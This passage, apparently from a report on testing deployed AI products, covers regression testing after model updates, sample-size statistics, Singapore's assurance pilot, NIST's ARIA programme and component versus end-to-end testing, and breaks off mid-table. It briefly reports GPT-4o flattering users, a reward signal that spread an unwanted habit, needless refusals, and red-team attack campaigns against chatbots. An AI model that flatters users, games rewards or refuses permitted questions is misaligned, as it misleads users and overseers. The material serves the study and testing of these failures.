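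Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing the same model on a separate, correctly configured server would not have detected the routing problem.

### Similar cases since then

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a spring 2026 case that more closely resembles the GPT-4o one. Users complained that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had got worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

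On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make the agent faster. On 26 March, it shipped an update that was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, and the agent kept losing the reasons for its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, which, combined with other prompt changes, made the agent worse at coding.

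The clearing fault got past code reviews, automated end-to-end tests and employees' own use. It occurred only after a long pause, and an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. A test could have caught it by setting the clock forward an hour, continuing for several turns and checking what the software sent to the model. Testers would also have needed the exact version that customers had, and Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use that version.

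The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic saw a 3% drop on one test only when it removed lines from the prompt one by one and used a broader set of tests. A drop of that size is within the chance variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of a single coding agent, so one run of each version could easily have missed it.

Sometimes there is no single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, and found several small problems and shifts in behaviour but no large one. The investigation seems to have missed at least one regression. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces that regression to a release of 1 October 2025 and dates the report of its cause to January 2026.

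Regressions can also build up over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about such creatures, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI also trained later models on text generated by earlier ones. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

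Goblins are mostly harmless, but testers who compare each version only with the one before could miss a slow rise in wrong refunds in the same way. If the failure rate went from 1% to 1.3%, they would need about 20,000 runs of each version to detect the change reliably. Several such steps could double the rate without being detected in any single comparison, so testers should also keep an old version as a fixed reference.

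### Retesting step by step

Before the hypothetical shop replaces the language model in its support assistant, its team needs to record the exact version of everything in the product, including the model, prompts, document index, filter, refund tool and settings. A product name isn't enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the names GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna referred to newer versions in ChatGPT than in Codex in August 2026. Outside suppliers may also change a component without telling anyone. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for regression testing of agents, gives the example of an invented support system whose accuracy falls from 93% to 71% after a model provider's silent update. A short daily set of tests would catch a drop of that size even when the shop has changed nothing.

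Next, the team traces what the change can affect. Many retrievers turn each document and each question into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and fetch the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The same model has to produce both embeddings. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model while questions still went through the old one. The comparisons were no longer meaningful, but the retriever returned the usual number of documents and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. The company didn't start investigating until a user complained.

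Testing the new embedding model alone would have shown nothing wrong. With a list of dependencies, the team would have known to replace both halves together. The case is a useful illustration, but the company reports behind it aren't public, and another incident in the paper can't have happened as described. In that incident, a comparison supposedly failed because 0.85 turned into 0.85000000000000001, but ordinary software stores both as the same number.

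The team then chooses its tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of important cases and past failures, which the team reruns after a change to the model, prompts, retrieval ranking or documents. The wording of the answers may change, but the new version must not add factual errors, leak more private data or refuse less reliably. The shop can keep the same questions, but it has to update the expected answers when its returns policy changes.

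Results vary between runs, so one failed case is weak evidence of a regression, but an overall score can hide a problem in one kind of case. *CASPER* (2026) looks for regressions in *slices*, groups of related cases on which the model should do about equally well, starting with the slices a change is most likely to affect. For the shop, late returns could form one slice and damaged goods another. If the team tests 20 unchanged slices at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely but takes nearly twice as many runs per slice.

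### Comparing the old and new versions

Suppose the old assistant fails in 1% of conversations and the team wants to know if the new one fails in 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the increase if it is real. Statisticians call the latter figure the test's *power*. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, the number of runs needed for each version is about

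*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 1% and 2%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs per version. With only 300 runs per version, the team would miss the doubling more than four times out of five.

*AgentAssay* defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality. That guards against false alarms, but a team that runs very few tests will hardly ever find a significant drop. It is safer to require evidence that the new version isn't much worse. If both versions really fail 1% of the time, about 1,550 runs of each give an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval will rule out an increase of one percentage point.

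Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number needed. Cases that both versions pass, or both fail, don't help to separate them. The comparison depends on *b*, the share of cases that only the new version fails, and *c*, the share that only the old version fails. The number of cases is then about

*n* = 7.85 × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²

The table applies this to the same rise from 1% to 2%.

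| How the old version's failures relate to the new version's | *b* | *c* | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new version fails every case the old one failed | 1% | 0% | about 800 |
| The new version fails half of them | 1.5% | 0.5% | about 1,600 |
| The failures are unrelated | 1.98% | 0.98% | about 2,300 |

The saving therefore depends on why conversations fail. Pairing cuts the work by about two-thirds if both versions always fail on the same difficult complaints, but it doesn't help if failures come from random variation in the model's wording.

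Testing on hard cases also helps. If the old version fails 10% of the time on a set of hard complaints and the new one fails 20% of the time, about 200 runs of each are enough to show that the new version is worse. Those runs don't show how often ordinary customers will encounter a failure.

### Releasing to a few users and going back

If the new version passes, the shop can give it to a small share of customers first, in a *canary release*. This exposes the new version to real questions and real services, but it finds small regressions slowly. With 10,000 refund conversations a month and a tenth of them on the new version, the shop would need about seven weeks to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. A canary release is much better at catching a fault that ruins a fifth of the conversations.

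It also catches only failures that somebody notices. Customers who get a refund they weren't entitled to won't complain, just as ChatGPT's users gave good ratings to a model that flattered them. The shop should have staff check a random sample of conversations against the current policy instead of relying on ratings.

Finally, the team needs a way to roll back the change. It should keep the old model, prompts and index together, because an old retriever with a new index could repeat the embedding mistake. It should also practise the rollback before it needs one. Rolling back can't recover refunds already paid, so a product that moves money needs a smaller first release than one that only answers questions.

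### Rules that tie retesting to change

Some laws require a new check when a product changes. They differ in what counts as a change and in how much a developer can settle in advance.

| Rule | What calls for a new check | What can change without one |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act, for high-risk systems | A "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Changes that the provider set out in the original assessment, including further learning |
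| United Nations Regulation 156, for vehicle software | An update that affects a system covered by the vehicle's approval | Updates that the manufacturer has assessed and recorded as having no such effect |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | Changes that follow a plan the FDA authorised along with the device |

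The vehicle rules come closest to the procedure above. They require manufacturers to have an audited process for managing updates, keep records of software versions, and assess what each update affects. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous version or reach a safe state. The United States doesn't apply this regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can demand a recall afterwards, so Waymo didn't need federal approval for the August 2025 release that made its cars pass school buses.

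The FDA's version is a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, the result each must achieve, and the risks the changes bring, separately and together. The maker of a sepsis warning model could retrain it on data from new patients every few months without applying again, as long as each version passed the tests in the plan. This is still strict, because the manufacturer has to fix the pass mark before it sees the results. OpenAI had no agreed pass mark for sycophancy when it weighed its testers' doubts against the A/B test.

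The AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance, but its definition of a substantial modification is harder to apply to unplanned changes. Often only testing can show whether a change affects compliance, so a provider that retests only after a substantial modification may never find out that it made one.

These rules would not normally cover a general chatbot or the shop's assistant. Even where they apply, they depend on the developer's forecast of what a change will do. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle, and Anthropic considered its 29 August change routine. A medical-device maker that made the same change as Anthropic to how its servers share requests might well record it as having no effect on the device.

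## Singapore's pilot tests of deployed AI applications

OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own updates before releasing them. Outside testers have less stake in a launch and may look for things the developer overlooked, but they need access to the product. In February 2025, Singapore started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn what outside testing requires. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, ran the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

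The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 firms that specialise in testing such applications. About half of these organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Each application had to use at least one language model and be live or about to go live. The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

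Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served the public. Most summarised documents or answered questions from retrieved text. Only three used a model to direct an agent's steps, so the pilot provides little evidence about products that move money or change records.

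### Choosing what to test

Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the teams tested some of them in the few weeks available. Inaccurate or incomplete answers came up in 15 of the 17 cases. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use case each came up in nine.

Some teams started with a long general list of AI risks and rated each one for their application. Others started by asking what could harm the deployer and the people affected, much as STPA begins with losses. The AI Verify Foundation found the general list more reassuring where regulators were involved. Starting from possible harms was often faster, but the team might have to justify its choices later.

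The testers then needed a measure for each risk:

| Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Ratios between the selection rates of different sexes and races |
| Standard Chartered's drafts of emails to wealthy clients | Inaccuracy | How often a draft invents or contradicts facts |
| Standard Chartered's drafts of emails to wealthy clients | Inconsistency | How similar the drafts are when the inputs are the same |
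| Changi Airport's chatbot | Needless refusals | Share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered |

The airport's measure matters because a chatbot that refuses every question would pass any test for harmful content.

### Summaries of colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads reports on colonoscopies and the tissue samples taken during them. A fine-tuned Claude model extracts key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consultancy, tested the application.

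The hospital worried about wrong facts and advice that departed from the guidelines. It also doubted the off-the-shelf score it had been using to judge summaries. Such scores may give every fact equal weight. A summary with seven of eight facts right would then score 87.5%, even if the error was in the number of polyps and changed the advice.

SoftServe tested the application's facts and recommendations separately. Medical experts had recorded the right answers for about 100 anonymised reports, and a program compared the application's eight facts and its recommendation with theirs. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into a program that derived the recommendation from a given set of facts. This let the team tell whether the model had misread a report or had read it correctly but not followed the guidelines.

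The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe shared some findings. In some cases the application got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation. Suppose a guideline calls for an early repeat examination if a patient has either many polyps or one large one. A model that misreads polyp size would still give the right advice for a patient with many polyps, but the same error could delay the examination of a patient with a single large one. A test of the advice alone would pass the first patient's summary and miss the error that could endanger the second.

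The test itself had faults because the program that encoded the guidelines lacked some unusual cases. To make automatic checking possible, the hospital also changed its prompt so that the application would list the facts in a fixed format instead of a paragraph. The tested version was therefore slightly different from the one that clinicians used. A sample of 100 is small for a hospital that hopes to stop checking every summary by hand. By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

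### Changi Airport's chatbot

AskMax is an airport chatbot that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transport and shops. One module filters questions, another retrieves airport information, a language model writes the reply, and a final module checks it. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms tested copies of the live chatbot.

PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts covering six kinds of harm, such as hate speech and help with crime. A language model scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The firm reported how many steps an attack took on average. The airport couldn't compare this result with an outside standard, because there is no agreed standard for how robust a public chatbot should be. PRISM Eval did compare AskMax with language models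 alone, but those lack its filters and retrieval.

Guardrails AI tested for invented answers, toxic language and needless refusals, using about 100 simulated conversations on each topic. To check for invented answers, an automatic judge split every reply into claims and looked for each one in the airport's knowledge base. The automatic judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment to match what the airport wanted, and people then reviewed a sample of the verdicts.

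The conversations and the judge both relied on a snapshot of the same knowledge base that the chatbot used. If that snapshot had listed an airline's former terminal, a chatbot that repeated the error would have passed, much as the hypothetical shop's wrong refund would.

### Test data and automatic judges

Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Public benchmarks helped only with general risks such as toxic content, because no public benchmark covers a company's own documents. Advai, which tested a scam-checking service called CheckMate, found that 450 ready-made prompts were a poor measure of how well the service resisted attack. Most teams instead used past records, questions written for the application, or simulated unusual cases.

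Most of the tests used a few hundred cases, which is too few to find rare failures. If a failure occurs independently in 0.01% of cases, a 99.99% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 92,000 prompts. In a column in the AI Verify Foundation's report, one of the founders of Guardrails AI wrongly estimates that about 10,000 are enough, but that many give only a 63% chance.

Language models acted as judges in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the report's text and table differ), and people reviewed outputs in about as many. The AI Verify Foundation considers model judges necessary for large tests but wants experts to compare the models' judgements with their own. Even a standard measure such as "faithfulness" can be defined in different ways. It may require the source to support an answer, or only not to contradict it. If AskMax made up a free shuttle bus that the knowledge base never mentions,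 the answer would fail under the stricter definition and pass under the looser one.

Some tests don't need a model as judge. Once the hospital's application listed its facts in a fixed format, ordinary code could compare them with the experts' answers.

### From the pilot to guidance

IMDA drew on the pilot, a public consultation and workshops to write its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). They cover invented or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. For each risk, testers first examine the whole application's output, then components such as filters and retrieval. There is no universal pass mark, so each organisation has to set its own.

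IMDA recommends component testing particularly when the output falls short of expectations. The hospital's results are a reason to do it even when the output looks good, at least for applications that could hurt someone, because some of the good advice was based on wrong facts. A team that tested components only after seeing bad advice would have missed those errors.

In July 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) presented these ideas to an international audience in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, part of a series of posts from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed AI institutes. The institute argues that a strong score on a model leaderboard doesn't show that a product is fit for use, because the model may still fail once a company adds its own documents and filters and conversations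 get longer.

The post goes further than the pilot on agents and recommends judging both the outcome and the path, with measures that suit how much freedom the agent has. Comparing the sequence of tool calls with a correct one works for an agent that follows a fixed procedure, but if the agent can choose its own route, it is better to check the state it leaves behind.

Singapore AISI also suggests two ways to set a pass mark. Some failures are unacceptable however rare they are, so the team must fix each one it finds and test again. For other failures, the team can compare the product with an earlier version, a similar product or people doing the same job. Such a comparison would help in cases like the pilot test of a customer-service chatbot from Fourtitude, a Malaysian company, where the testers found it hard to interpret a rate of successful attacks without a baseline.

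### NIST's three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a different approach in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST wrote three tasks to stand in for more serious ones. The first, discussing a television series without giving away the plot, stood in for keeping private information secret. The others were planning meals for someone with dietary needs and planning a journey.

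NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- In *model testing*, a fixed script of three to eight prompts went to the application. Despite the name, this tested the application and not its model alone.
- In *red teaming*, people tried to make it break its rules.
- In *field testing*, people used it for the task as they normally would, then filled in a questionnaire.

An application could break its rules by revealing something forbidden or by withholding something allowed. Trained assessors annotated 508 conversations. NIST (2025) reports 49 calibrated judgements that an application had broken a rule and 218 that it hadn't, a violation rate of 18%. Among the uncalibrated judgements that reached a verdict, the rate was 29%. Neither percentage is a failure rate for ordinary users, because the conversations include deliberate attacks.

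NIST published example scores for three of the applications. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means the application is less valid and reliable.

| Kind of test | Journey planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each one covers a different application and task. The overall score in each column equals the worst of the three above it, which came from a different kind of test in each column. The meal planner scored much better in red teaming than on the script, although the script had only eight prompts, so a few bad answers could produce a bad score. The television guide did worst with ordinary users, whose own ratings (5.00) were harsher than the assessors' labels (3.58).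 Singapore's teams mostly had to guess how people would use their applications, and field testing lets testers observe some of that use.

### What outside testers need

Testers need the assembled product, with its real filters, tools and memory. Singapore AISI recommends accessing it as users do, in a copy isolated from live services. Arranging access takes work. The airport's chatbot developer spent about a week building a connection for PRISM Eval, and Guardrails AI needed the airport to raise its request limit. Five of the 17 teams had trouble with connections or speed, and five had trouble with confidentiality.

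Testers also need logs of what happened inside the application. Advai could send messages to CheckMate and retrieve the traces, and knowing how the agent passed work from one step to the next helped Advai design better attacks. Four teams in the pilot lacked traces detailed enough to test or debug the intermediate steps.

The deployer should give the testers a list of component versions and keep those versions fixed during the test, as the snapshot of the airport's knowledge base did for one component. Otherwise a good result may apply only to a version of the product that is no longer in use. The testers should also record the versions of their own tools, since PRISM Eval upgraded its platform partway through the pilot and the scripts for AskMax stopped working.

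Testers need a statement of what the product is for, who will use it and what it must refuse. NIST could count wrongly withheld information only because it had written down what each application was allowed to share. CheckMate accepts almost any message a user finds suspicious, so Advai had trouble even defining a normal input.

A tester who can reach only the public chat window can still find harmful replies and needless refusals, and can publish them without the deployer's permission. But the tester can't see which part of AskMax refused a question, whether correct advice was based on wrong facts, or whether a score changed a month later because of an update or by chance. The 12 applications in the pilot that served only staff can't be tested this way because they have no public chat window.

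Advai and CheckMate warned, however, that publishing too much about a product's internal design makes it easier to attack. Deployers can reduce this risk by sharing the design with testers in confidence and publishing only the test's scope, the versions tested and the results.

### How much the pilots prove

The organisers of Singapore's pilot "sought no access to the actual results", because they wanted to learn how companies choose and run tests. The pilot is therefore good evidence about the obstacles but can't show how many faults outside testers find or miss. Resaro, another of the testing firms, reports in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same model could pass or fail tests for invented answers depending on the prompt and the subject. That gives some support for testing whole applications, but Resaro sells such tests.

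The deployers were also volunteers, and they chose which risks to test. Companies with weak products or something to hide had little reason to join. A follow-up programme, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), began in July 2025, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 new cases from 2026, several of which involve agents. More cases will broaden the lessons but won't remove the bias in who takes part.

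NIST's ARIA programme has the same bias. NIST published scores without naming the applications, and Singapore didn't collect scores, though it named most of the applications. A hospital or shop therefore can't look up how well a product did in either programme before choosing it.

Some of ARIA's findings may never have been published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day red-teaming exercise in October 2024, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. NIST reportedly never published the results, so other testers couldn't check whether those attacks worked on the products they were testing.

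## What whole-product testing costs and what component tests can cover

The eight methods in the cases above require different resources. A hazard analysis needs people who know the design, comparing two versions can take thousands of runs, and finding the cause of a failure requires detailed traces.

| Method and case | Question it answers | Access it needs | Gives a failure rate? | Finds the cause? | Main cost |
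|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis (calendar agent) | How could this design cause harm? | Design documents and the people who know them | No | Lists possible causes in advance | Days to months of skilled people's time |
| Red teaming (Microsoft) | Can someone make the product cause harm? | The running product | No | Sometimes, with traces | Skilled testers' time |
| Fault injection (MCP-Injector) | What happens when a part breaks? | Control of an interface | Yes, for the chosen mix of faults | Yes, because the testers caused the fault | 58 hours of runs and 18 of grading |
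| Ablation (Astra in two harnesses) | How much does each part add? | The ability to remove or swap parts | Yes, for each configuration | Shows which part matters | A full set of runs per configuration |
| Closed-loop simulation (Waymo) | How does the product behave when its actions change what comes next? | The software and a realistic simulator | Yes, if the simulator is accurate | Only with traces | Building and checking the simulator |
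| Failure attribution (Who&When) | Which step caused this failure? | Full traces of failed runs | No | Yes, but often wrongly | Nearly half an hour of an expert's time per trace |
| Retesting (GPT-4o) | Did a change make the product worse? | Both versions and the same test cases | Yes, for each version | Only as far as the change | About 2,300 runs per version to detect a rise from 1% to 2% |
| Outside testing (Singapore) | Does a deployed application handle the risks its owner named? | A copy of the product, ideally with traces | Yes, on the chosen test cases | Only with traces | A few weeks per application |

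Fault injection is the only method here that reliably gives both a failure rate and a cause, and only for faults that someone thought to inject. A team that wants to know how often its product fails and why therefore has to combine methods.

### The price of a run

Iannillo and colleagues spent about 58 hours running agents on their own computers for their MCP-Injector experiment, or about two and a half minutes for each of 1,350 runs. Grading the results with a language model took another 18 hours. These times leave out earlier rounds of the experiment. The researchers also paid about $800 to have GPT-4o classify the reported incidents, but other teams can reuse the resulting mix of faults for free.

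Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 a run. They ran most configurations only once. Running everything five times to measure chance variation would have cost around $200,000. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week before they built shared software to run the benchmarks.

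The price of a run varies enormously. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives the cost of model fees on seven of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Median cost per task | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | $0.44 | $0.01 to $3.61 |
| General assistance (GAIA) | $0.85 | $0.05 to $17.14 |
| Fixing software issues | $3.26 | $0.08 to $32.00 |

The median cost of running one agent on all seven is about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through the software benchmark SWE-bench Multimodal at more than $2,200 with the most expensive model. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that costs estimated from a sample of tasks may not match those of a full run, so a team should measure its own costs.

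At 44 cents a conversation, the hypothetical shop would pay about $2,000 to run 2,300 conversations on each of two versions of its support assistant. Across the range of prices for customer service, the bill could be from $46 to $16,600. Playing the customer and grading the replies would cost extra.

People's time can easily cost more than the model. Spending two minutes checking each of the 4,600 conversations would take staff 153 hours. A program can do most of this work by comparing the shop's ledger with the refund each test customer should have received. But if one version fails in 1% of conversations and the other in 2%, staff will still have about 69 failures to explain. At the pace of the experts who labelled Who&When, that would take about another 30 hours.

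### Shortcuts made for leaderboards

Ndzomga found that testers could cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still rank agents in nearly the same order. They would keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails don't help much in ranking them. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable, especially when the harness changed.

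That makes the shortcut useful for choosing between two models for the shop's assistant, but poor for deciding whether the assistant is safe to release. An assistant that fails in 1% of conversations passes nearly every test case nearly every time, so the filter would discard most of the test cases, which are also the ones where a regression would appear.

*EarlyEval* instead saves money by predicting the outcome of a run and stopping it early. This may work well for ranking coding agents, but the shop needs to know whether the assistant refunds the right amount, and a run that stops before the assistant calls the refund tool can't show that.

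### The cost of hazard analysis

A hazard analysis needs almost no computing, but it takes up people's time. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months to analyze the insulin system. The image-tool analysis drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The sepsis analysis needed much less preparation, with one early meeting and a published paper as its main source. These figures cover only information gathering, and the researchers were also developing a new guideline, so a company's routine analysis would look different.

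Google piloted STPA on its own services, which took two engineers five months of part-time work, according to a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas cited in Mylius (2025), *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The engineers found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." That estimate was made in hindsight, and a company has reason to overstate its own success. Even so, one major outage at Google's scale probably costs far more than the engineers' time.

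Later analyses seem to have been quicker. In a USENIX article on site reliability engineering, Google engineers wrote that each analysis takes some engineer-weeks and that they have found hundreds of scenarios in all. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes spending an hour and a half with the developers of a planned Google Maps system and finding about three gaps in its design. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) reports that analysing a training programme took about 50 hours over four months. Its presenters called the result accurate but not exhaustive.

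These figures exclude the time needed to learn the method. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half the people who registered for the company's first three-day workshop attended, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own system. The shop would probably do better to hire someone experienced for a few days than to train its own staff.

### The case for testing parts alone

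If component tests could establish that the whole product is safe, the shop could avoid most of the cost of end-to-end runs. Engineers call the formal version of this argument *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each component has a *contract* made up of an assumption, *A*, about the inputs it may receive and a guarantee, *G*, about what it will do with them. The refund tool might assume a valid order number and a plain decimal amount, and guarantee to pay exactly that amount once.

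Let *E* stand for what customers and other outsiders may do, and *S* for the safety of the whole product. The argument has four premises:

1. Every part *i* has a stated contract and keeps it: *Aᵢ* ⇒ *Gᵢ*.
2. Each part receives only inputs that its contract covers: *E* and the other parts' guarantees ⇒ *Aᵢ*.
3. The guarantees together make the product safe: *G₁* and *G₂* and … and *Gₙ* ⇒ *S*.
4. The parts affect one another only through their interfaces.

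If all four hold, we can conclude *S* without running the whole product. In an agent, the model's output goes to the tool and the tool's reply goes back to the model, so each contract relies on the other. The argument isn't circular because it proceeds one step at a time. If every guarantee has held so far, the next part receives an acceptable input and meets its own guarantee, and the same reasoning applies at each step until the run ends.

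Google's engineers used a similar approach for years, setting a *service level objective*, or reliability target, for each component and checking that it met the needs of whatever depended on that component. According to the USENIX article, this practice accounts for much of Google's reliability but isn't enough to prevent losses that must never happen, such as a privacy breach.

#### Does every part have a contract?

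The refund tool offers a usable guarantee, and a database or a program that checks permissions can too. Usable guarantees are harder to write for a language model. "Base the answer on the supplied documents" is one, though the model will keep it only some of the time, but "Be helpful" is too vague because nobody can say exactly when the model has broken it.

When parts keep their contracts most but not all of the time, and the argument's other premises hold, the product fails no more often than the sum of its parts' failure rates. To keep the shop's assistant below 1%, each of its four components would have to fail less than 0.25% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about 1,200 clean tests of each component, or 4,800 in all, while 300 clean runs of the whole product would support the same 1% limit. Component tests are usually much cheaper per run, but they're an inefficient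 way to bound a product's failure rate.

#### Do the contracts cover the real inputs?

A component can work as specified in one product and cause a disaster in another. Holthaus gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software that had worked correctly on the Ariane 4. The software converted a number into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On the first Ariane 5 flight, the number was too large. The rocket's computer processed the resulting error output as flight data, and the rocket veered off course and self-destructed.

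The guardrails that She and colleagues tested had a similar problem with attached documents. Customers can also write anything, so no list of inputs for the shop's language model will be complete.

Even a well-chosen set of inputs can become outdated when the product's own team changes nothing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some model providers swap the model behind an address without notice, and that resellers may supply differently compressed versions of the same model.

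The team can partly test this assumption while the product runs. The refund tool can reject an amount with a currency sign and raise an alarm instead of failing quietly. The team can also collect the inputs each component received last month and compare them with the inputs in its tests. Neither check helps much with free text, because it is hard to say what counts as a new kind of input.

#### Do the contracts add up to a safe product?

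The shop's outdated returns page is a counterexample, because every component met its specification. Klein's system for Google Maps had a similar flaw. It compared each list of closed roads with the previous list and added any new closures to the map. If adding a closure failed, the next comparison showed no difference, so the closure never reached the map and the directions could send drivers into a parade. The design assumed that the previous list matched the map, but no part of the system guaranteed that.

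Google's 2021 outage shows that a safeguard can meet its specification and still fail to prevent harm. A program that reduces unused computing quotas received a usage figure for one service that was far too low, so it calculated a smaller quota, as designed. A safeguard delayed the change for several weeks so that somebody could object, but the engineers were not notified that a change was pending. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

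USENIX's *STPA for Software Workshop* claims that most outages of this type come from interactions between parts that each work as specified. Its organisers gave no count, and they were advertising a method for finding such interactions.

However, a team can check this premise without running the product, as Doshi and colleagues did for their calendar agent's rules. Checking it before anyone writes code takes less work than most other checks.

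#### Do the parts interact only through interfaces?

AI products often break this condition. The calendar agent's model reads private events and writes emails in the same context. Two filters may depend on the same service. Anthropic's compiler bug was somewhere nobody would have identified as an interface. The GPT-4o update combined its changes inside the model during training, where a tester can't put a stand-in between them.

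Engineers can restore some of the separation. If a second copy of the model writes the email after seeing only the meeting's new time, the appointment can't influence its wording. Ordinary code can also check permissions outside the model. Tests of that check can then cover nearly all of the risk of unauthorized actions, whatever a user persuades the model to attempt.

### What component tests do better

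Component tests are faster and cheaper. The shop can send thousands of made-up orders to the refund tool in the time its assistant takes to hold a few conversations, and ordinary code can check every payment. The same input to the tool should give the same result each time, so one failure is enough to show a fault, whereas a failed end-to-end run may be due to chance.

When a component test fails, developers also know which component failed without reading traces. Component tests can cover conditions that rarely occur in full runs, such as an order with three partial refunds. They can also reveal errors behind a correct final answer, as they did at Changi General Hospital.

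Tests can also be reused. If the shop's website and its telephone assistant use the same refund tool, one set of tests covers the tool's contract for both. Each product then needs only a small test to check that it sends the tool acceptable requests.

Skipping component checks can waste expensive runs. Kapoor and colleagues paid for runs with one customer-service harness, then had to discard the results when they discovered that test data had leaked into it. Comparing the harness's examples with the benchmark's tasks beforehand would probably have revealed the leak for almost nothing.

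### Too many combinations to test

If a company sells a product with six components and supports three versions of each, customers could have any of 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Testing every combination with 300 conversations would take 218,700 runs and cost about $96,000 at 44 cents per run.

If most faults depend on the versions of only one or two components, the company can test far fewer products. Six components form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, for 135 in total. Each product covers 15 of these combinations, and a well-chosen set of 12 products, called a *covering array*, covers them all. Running 300 conversations on each product takes 3,600 runs and costs about $1,600.

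*Pairwise testing* of this kind would suit a fault like the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses, which arose from two parts in combination. It can miss faults that appear only when three particular versions are combined. The 12 products can cover at most 240 of the 540 possible three-version combinations, so at least 300 are never tested. In the invented break-in example, much of the agent's success depended on having all three parts.

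Covering every pair of versions also doesn't ensure that the test conversations include the conditions that trigger a fault. Claude Code's clearing fault would have appeared only in conversations with a long pause, whichever versions were tested.

### A test plan for the support assistant

The shop can use component tests for the parts with clearly specified behavior and end-to-end runs where the argument above doesn't hold. The plan below is based on assumed figures of 44 cents a conversation and 10,000 refund conversations a month.

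| When | End-to-end tests | Runs | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
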